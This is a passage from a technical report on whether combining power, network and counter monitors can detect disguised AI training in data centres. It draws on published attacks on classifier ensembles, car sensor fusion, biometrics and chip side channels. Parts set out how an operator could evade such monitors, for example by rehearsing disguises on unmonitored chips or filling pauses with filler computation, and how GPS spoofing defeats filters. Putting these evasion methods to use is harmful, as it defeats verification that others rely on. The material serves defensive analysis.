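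*ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) combined many more classifiers, 22 for photographs and 72 for digits, each trained on images that had undergone one transformation, such as rotation or noise removal. The combination made fewer mistakes than adversarial training against most attacks that did not take the defence into account. Against an attacker who knew everything about the defence and fooled the classifiers one after another, it resisted more than 90 per cent of lightly altered images, but 71.8 per cent of the most heavily altered ones fooled it. Each of those took 34 seconds to produce, about 170 times as long as an attacker unaware of the defence needed per image. With 72 classifiers, it took 310 times as long.

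Fooling the components in turn is a weaker method than the joint search that He and colleagues used. Meng and colleagues also tried a joint search, and the attacks succeeded more often as the attacker learned about more of the components. They argued that the alterations would be easy to notice, since a separate detector caught 89.8 per cent of the altered digits. He and colleagues had already fooled that last-layer detector on photographs, and the attacker in Meng and colleagues' test did not try to evade it.

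Some combinations have provable guarantees. In randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. This guarantees, with high probability, that no alteration below a certain size will change the label. When Meng and colleagues tested it on photographs that an undefended classifier had labelled correctly, its error rate stayed between 57 and 65 per cent for all the attacks and strengths they tried. However, it also made more errors than the undefended classifier on unaltered images.

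Monitoring has no exact equivalent of this guarantee, because no one has defined how far a disguised run may differ from an ordinary one. The closest counterpart is probably the limit on hidden computation that Kimpson and colleagues calculated from energy use, which applies to any schedule the operator chooses. Like randomised smoothing, it gives up precision for generality.

### Does the result carry over to GPUs?

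The joint attack translates easily. If lost training progress takes the place of distortion, and the evidence from each channel takes the place of the penalties, the operator wants to minimise

lost training + c × (sum of the evidence from all the channels)

A common-cause evasion is a good solution to this problem. It is harder to say whether a good enough solution exists, because the operator's position differs from the image attacker's in several ways.

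The image attacker can set 3,072 values independently, but an operator who changes the training schedule may cause side effects in other channels. This is the strongest reason to expect combined monitoring to do better than combined image defences.

He and colleagues counted a 60 per cent increase in image distortion as a failure of the defence because nobody could see the difference. A 60 per cent increase in the computation needed for a training run would turn 100 days into 160. A second channel could therefore be worth adding even if it helped only as much as the image defences did, provided the extra burden fell on training. The published overheads of single-channel disguises suggest that it sometimes would.

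An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier follows a gradient through it. An operator disguising AI training cannot calculate a gradient through a power supply and a network switch, and would have to rely on a simulation or on trial and error. Meng and colleagues tested their combined defence with a trial-and-error attack that needs only the classifier's final label and makes up to 5,000 attempts per image. The alterations it produced were roughly 1.4 to 16 times as large as those against an undefended classifier.

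A training operator would need about 42 hours on one GPU to make 5,000 attempts at 30 seconds each. Across a whole facility, with five-minute windows, the same number would take 17 days. A large run could accommodate either delay. But the verifier would have recordings of any attempts made inside a monitored building, and the failed ones would look like training. The operator would therefore want to rehearse on unmonitored chips, or hide the attempts within small training runs that the agreement permits.

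Attackers of image classifiers do noticeably worse when they don't know the defence, so keeping the detector secret would help a cloud provider, though probably not a state whose rival insists on inspecting it. Rahman and Tajdari's white-box round is the closest GPU counterpart to the attacks on image classifiers.

In most of these studies the attacker runs a new search for every image. An operator needs to find only one schedule that works and can then use it on every GPU for the whole run, while the verifier has to be ready for all possible schedules. But the schedule has to keep working, and an attack that succeeded 71.8 per cent of the time would pass ten independent windows in a row less than 4 per cent of the time. Windows of the same run are rarely independent, though, and a good disguise may pass nearly all of them.

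Because of these differences, the image results apply much more to some combinations of monitors than to others. Two detectors that read the same recording are in almost the same position as the defences that He and colleagues attacked. This is true of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and its added rule, which share one current trace, and largely true of the nine counters that reach Rahman and Tajdari's classifier through one software interface.

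A power meter and a network tap are more like Philippon and Gagné's ensemble of separate networks, each given a different question. The two instruments share no parts, and a rhythm in the power load is different evidence from a regular exchange between the same chips. Those networks held up best among the ordinarily trained ensembles, but their accuracy still fell from 86 per cent on unaltered images to 26 per cent under attack. The networks all received the same image, just as both instruments measure effects of the same training schedule.

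A verifier could build a combined monitor by hardening the power detector and the network detector separately and then joining their verdicts, but in Grefenstette and colleagues' image tests this approach did no better than one large neural network. Training a single detector on disguises aimed at both channels would be closer to the version that gained 5 points, and it would require recordings of the same disguised runs in both channels.

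A test of such a monitor would have to avoid the mistake that Fort found. Just as an altered image is an evasion only if it stays close to the original, a disguised run is one only if it still trains a model. Reports of a successful disguise should therefore include how fast the model's loss fell and how much computation that took. Rahman and Tajdari did not report these, so some of the runs that escaped their classifier may have trained too slowly to matter.

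Testing whether the combination helps would mean comparing the least disguise a training run needs to evade the power meter alone, the network tap alone, and both together. The results of He and colleagues for digits and photographs differ on whether evading combined defences takes a larger change than evading each one separately. For training runs, no one has measured the disguise needed to evade the network tap alone or both together.

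## Attacks on systems that combine physical sensors

Systems that combine different kinds of sensor are a closer precedent for pairing a power meter with a network tap than groups of image classifiers that all receive the same picture. Researchers have attacked these multi-sensor systems in self-driving cars and in identity checks that use faces and fingerprints. In chip security, the attacker is the one who combines sensors, to extract a secret that the chip's designer tried to hide.

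### One traffic cone and two sensors

Self-driving cars usually detect obstacles with cameras and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Many researchers considered this combination a defence in itself because they assumed nobody could fool both sensors at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*.

Earlier attacks each targeted one sensor. A sticker changes an object's colours, which affects the camera but barely affects the lidar. A laser aimed at the scanner creates false lidar points, but nobody had shown that it could also fool the camera's software. Cao and colleagues changed an object's shape, which alters both the camera image and the laser reflections. The attacker never touched the car's sensors.

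They started with a computer model of an ordinary object and moved points on its surface by up to 2 centimetres in each direction, searching for a shape that both the camera's and the lidar's neural networks would miss. The search was joint, like the attack by He and colleagues on image defences, and it assumed full knowledge of the car's software. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the object, so a successful attack would defeat any rule for combining the two detection results, even one that reports an obstacle when either network does.

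Cao and colleagues tested altered objects on four pairs of networks from two open-source driving systems, one of them Baidu's Apollo, using 100 recorded road scenes for each kind of object. The altered traffic cones and benches escaped detection in every scene, and the altered toy cars in 91 to 97 per cent. When alterations were limited to 1 centimetre, the cone still escaped in 93 per cent of scenes, and at half a centimetre it escaped in 76 per cent. In a survey of 105 people, the altered cone was judged as innocent-looking as an ordinary one.

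The attack also worked with physical objects. A lidar on a real car missed a 3D-printed cube in 107 of 108 readings, and a camera and a lidar both missed a small printed cone at 18 of 20 positions on a model road. In a driving simulator, a simulated car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one. Cao and colleagues did not try the whole attack on a real self-driving car. The best defence they tested let 66 per cent of attacks through.

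Changing a training schedule is like changing the cone's shape, since one change can affect both the power trace and the network traffic. Energy storage is more like the sticker because it affects only the power meter. However, disguising a training run is more expensive than denting a cone, which costs the attacker almost nothing.

The attack also depended heavily on a good simulation. Cao and colleagues modelled both sensors so they could calculate which way to move each point. Random changes of a similar size fooled the car in 8 per cent of scenes, and a trial-and-error search that tried 2,000 shapes per scene succeeded in 9 per cent. An operator without an accurate model of the verifier's meter and tap might do similarly badly. But operators can record their own buildings for months, which should help them develop such a model.

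### A spoofed sensor that took over

Self-driving cars also combine sensors to locate themselves. They typically use GPS, an inertial sensor that measures acceleration and rotation, and a lidar whose readings the software matches to a detailed map. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied whether an attacker could defeat this combination by spoofing only the GPS, which means broadcasting false satellite signals.

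Most of these systems use a Kalman filter, which weights each new reading by how reliable it seems. For a position along a line, the filter calculates

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the filter's own estimate and R is the variance of the reading. If P is 1 and R is 9, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the reading. If P is 81, it moves nine tenths of the way. The filter also ignores a reading as an outlier if

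(reading − old estimate)² / (P + R) > 3.84

With distances in centimetres, the filter in this example would accept a jump of about 6 centimetres when P is 1 and about 19 centimetres when P is 81. A more uncertain filter accepts larger errors and follows them more closely.

Shen and colleagues first looked for the largest error that ten seconds of spoofing could cause in Apollo's filter. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, it was less than 8 centimetres. In a recording of a real drive, the error in 76 per cent of the ten-second periods stayed below the roughly 90 centimetres needed to push a car off a local road. Fusion therefore protected the car most of the time, but in 14 per cent of the periods the error grew exponentially and exceeded 2 metres. In those periods, the filter came to follow the false GPS so closely that it rejected the unspoofed lidar readings as outliers. This happened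 when the filter and the lidar were both relatively uncertain.

The attacker could not read the filter's uncertainty but could follow the car. In the first stage of the attack, the attacker adds a small constant GPS error to see whether the car drifts in its lane. If it does, the filter is probably vulnerable, and the attacker quickly increases the error. The table gives the success rates on the Apollo recording for attacks lasting up to two minutes.

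| Attack | Off the road | Into the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 98% | 97% |
| First stage only | 14% | 7% |
| Second stage only | 10% | 5% |
| Random false positions | 4% | 0.2% |

With the best settings for each of six recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time for the first goal and 91 per cent for the second. With settings chosen from other drives, it succeeded 84 and 81 per cent of the time on average. Shen and colleagues tested the attack on recordings and in a simulator, and did not spoof a real self-driving car.

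The most useful lesson for data centres is that persistent disagreement between channels should lead to an investigation. Suppose an operator smooths the power draw and forges the chips' counters, so that only the network tap still records regular exchanges. A combining rule that treated the outlier as faulty would discard the only good evidence. A verifier could judge each channel on its own as well as in combination. Shen and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for cars, in which a camera that detects lane markings works separately from the filter.

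A data-centre operator would have one advantage over the car's attacker, who had to wait for the filter to become uncertain. The operator chooses the permitted work and can make it as noisy as it likes. But the attack on the car relied on feedback. Its first stage revealed when the filter was vulnerable, and without that stage the success rate fell from 98 to 10 per cent. A verifier could deny the operator similar feedback by keeping its running scores secret, unless the operator had its own copy of the detector.

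*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares a single false jump of 10 metres in position with ten steps of 1 metre, which are much harder to detect, and proposes a detector for both. A verifier that regularly updated its model of a facility's normal work could face the same problem, because an operator might change that work a little at a time. Comparing new readings with the original recordings as well would make gradual changes harder to hide.

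### Attacks on cars since 2025

The studies of 2020 and 2021 tested driving software that is now several versions old, but newer work still finds ways around fusion. Some newer attacks make the false signal agree with the sensor that should expose it. In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, Jung and Yoon (2025) used a second inertial sensor to estimate the target's motion and fitted the false GPS positions to it, and the target's check did not detect them in their experiments. According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), a skilled spoofer can also evade fusion filters by keeping the false route consistent with the car's real movements and the road network.

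One countermeasure is to compare the angles at which the satellite signals arrive, because false signals can produce a route that matches the car's movements and still come from the wrong direction. Many cars lack the antennas this requires. Verifiers would similarly want to measure something that an operator cannot adjust just by changing the schedule, such as how much data a run has to exchange to update a given number of weights.

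Some attacks defeat sensor fusion by deceiving only one sensor. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2022 attack that used false lidar points to fool all eight detection algorithms tested, including some that combined lidar with a camera. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so false points along the line of sight to a real vehicle still match the camera image. Checks that compare signals in a data centre could have the same weakness, since many invented counter values would be consistent with a genuine power trace.

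The survey also describes a 2025 attack that delayed lidar data by a single frame. This reduced the accuracy of 3D detection by 88.5 per cent, because the software combined readings from different moments. If a verifier expects a dip in power and a burst of network traffic at the same instant, a half-second error between two clocks could hide a real match or create a false one. The verifier would therefore need to control the clocks as well as the instruments.

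In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tried to make camera and lidar data both show an object that was not there. In 400 recorded scenes, they inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the camera image and matching points into the lidar data. The detector reported the false object in 85.5 per cent of scenes. They had no spoofing equipment and only simulated its effects on the data. They took the false objects from real recordings and did not test the picture or the lidar points alone. The detector might have accepted realistic lidar points without a matching picture, so the result is weak evidence that agreement between the sensors fooled it.

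The survey lists a 2024 attack in which one object affected camera, lidar and radar together. Cao and colleagues had hoped that adding radar might make their attack on camera and lidar harder. *AdvMTO* (2026) extends the single-object approach to detectors that also use earlier frames, by working out what camera and lidar would record of the same object over time. A data-centre monitor that followed a training run for hours could similarly face a disguise designed for the whole period.

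Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and found that only six attacked the step that combines sensor data. Sixteen proposed defences based on combining sensors, often without evidence that these would withstand a coordinated attack. Proposals for monitoring data centres often lack this evidence too.

Driving research now has better tests to copy. The *ATLAS* benchmark (2026) adds or removes lidar points in the same set of recordings, so researchers can compare detectors using lidar alone with those that also use a camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) disturbs one sensor at a time to trace how the error spreads through the combined system. A set of simultaneous power, network and counter recordings would allow both kinds of test on disguised training.

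### Faking one trait in an identity check

A biometric system compares a person's face, fingerprint or other trait with a stored record and scores each comparison. Systems that combine traits were widely thought to be more secure, because an impostor would have to fake all of them. The system's owner controls the sensors, so an impostor can change only what they record. Unlike a dented cone, a fake fingerprint affects only one sensor.

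*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes a way to test this belief. The researchers assumed that an impostor could fake either a face or a fingerprint, but not both, and replaced the impostor's score for the faked trait with a genuine user's score. Studies that made the same assumption about fakes found that combined systems could be vulnerable to a single fake.

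How vulnerable a system is depends on how it combines its sensors' scores. Suppose a biometric system checks a fingerprint and one other trait. Genuine users score about 0.8 on each and impostors about 0.2, and the system admits anyone whose average is above 0.5. An impostor with a perfect fake fingerprint averages about 0.5 and will get in about half the time. If the system uses the lower of the two scores instead, the impostor still scores about 0.2, so the fake doesn't help. This stricter rule also turns away more genuine users. If each trait gives a poor reading for 5 per cent of them, and the errors are independent, the system refuses almost 10 per cent.

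A verifier that raises the alarm when any channel indicates training follows the stricter rule, because a workload passes only if its most suspicious channel looks acceptable. Adding the channels' scores is closer to averaging them and has the weakness shown earlier with replayed counter readings.

Even the strict rule, which requires both traits to match, can leave a combined system easier to fool than a system that uses one trait. Suppose the designer wants to admit at most 1 per cent of ordinary impostors. If the two traits are independent, each check can admit 10 per cent, because only 1 per cent will pass both by chance. An impostor with a perfect fake of one trait then gets in 10 per cent of the time. The same impostor would get in 1 per cent of the time if the system used only the other trait and had the same target.

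The same thing can happen with the "any" rule in a data centre. In the earlier example, three channels had to share a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, which cut each channel's detection rate from 50 to about 35 per cent. If an operator blinded two of them, the verifier would catch about 35 per cent of disguised runs, fewer than the 50 per cent it would have caught using the third channel alone.

Fakes made in practice are less reliable than these examples assume. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016) points out that a fake's score depends on the technique, materials and image used to make it, and rarely matches a genuine user's. Tests that assume perfect fakes may therefore be too pessimistic and lead designers to choose rules that reject too many genuine users. For data centres, the perfect fake is a reasonable model of replayed counter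 readings, but it is too pessimistic for most disguised workloads, which leave some evidence.

*A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (2019) describes systems that combine the scores of several tests for fakes, and others that combine such a test with the comparison between a person's sample and the stored record. A verifier could similarly check whether each channel's data are authentic before using them to classify the workload. These biometric studies are all at least seven years old, and a search found no test from 2025 or 2026 of a combined biometric system against fakes, so it is unclear how well current systems would resist them.

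### Two ways of listening to a chip

In attacks on chip security, the attacker uses sensors to learn what a chip is doing, as a verifier would. *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks and Discussion on their Case-Progressing Potential* (2019) describes how attackers extract encryption keys from measurements of a chip's power use. In differential power analysis, the attacker records the power during thousands of encryptions and guesses a small part of the key. For each guess, the attacker predicts whether a certain bit inside the chip was 0 or 1 during each encryption, sorts the recordings into two groups by that prediction, and compares the groups' averages. A small difference remains after the noise averages out if the guess is right, but it largely disappears if the guess is wrong.

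A chip also emits electromagnetic radiation, which an attacker can record with an antenna. The survey reports that attackers gain an advantage by combining channels that leak different kinds of information. In these attacks, the attacker owns both instruments, and the chip's designer, who wants to hide the key, cannot interfere with either.

*Multi-Screaming-Channel Attacks* (2025) reviews attacks that combine physical signals, including one that used power and electromagnetic recordings against DES, an old encryption standard. A second channel can add information or help cancel noise. Some researchers joined the two recordings end to end and extracted features from the whole, which is a form of pooling. Others used each channel separately to estimate the probability of each of the 256 possible values of a piece of the key, then added or averaged the probabilities across channels, which is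 closer to verdict fusion.

The gains varied, and in some cases the extra channel added more noise than information. Suppose two channels carry the same signal, but the second has independent noise with three times the standard deviation. A plain average of the two has 2.5 times the noise variance of the first channel alone, so the attacker needs 2.5 times as many recordings. If the attacker instead weights each channel by its reliability, the variance is 10 per cent lower than with the first channel alone. A poor second channel therefore helps slightly if the verifier knows how noisy it is, and can make the result worse otherwise. Learning the weights requires recordings from both channels.

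The strongest reason to hope that combining sensors helps comes from circuits balanced to hide their power use. For every part that switches on, a matching part switches off, so the total current stays nearly constant whatever the data. But the matching parts are in slightly different places, so an antenna close to one picks up more of its radiation than of its partner's. A power meter can therefore give a steady reading while the antenna still picks up information about the data. Chip designers know of this weakness, but a search found no measurements of how much a balanced circuit leaks this way, so the argument rests on the physics.

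An operator who fills the pauses in training with useless calculations keeps the total power level, much as a balanced circuit does, but the filler and the gradient exchange use different parts of the machine. A second instrument that responds to where or how the power is used might tell them apart. A network tap should be able to, and so might the antenna that Kimpson and colleagues suggest for estimating a chip's clock speed.

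The comparison with chip attacks is limited because a chip's designer has to finish the circuit before the attacker starts measuring it, whereas a data-centre operator can keep changing the disguise. The attacker can also have the chip repeat an operation thousands of times on known data and work out what the recordings should show for each guess at the key. Verifiers usually can't make such predictions. They could come closest by rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware and comparing the results with what each instrument recorded, so chip-security methods may be most useful for checking a specific declaration. A good first test would be to fill the pauses and use a current probe beside the chip to check whether the filler leaves a pattern that the facility meter misses.
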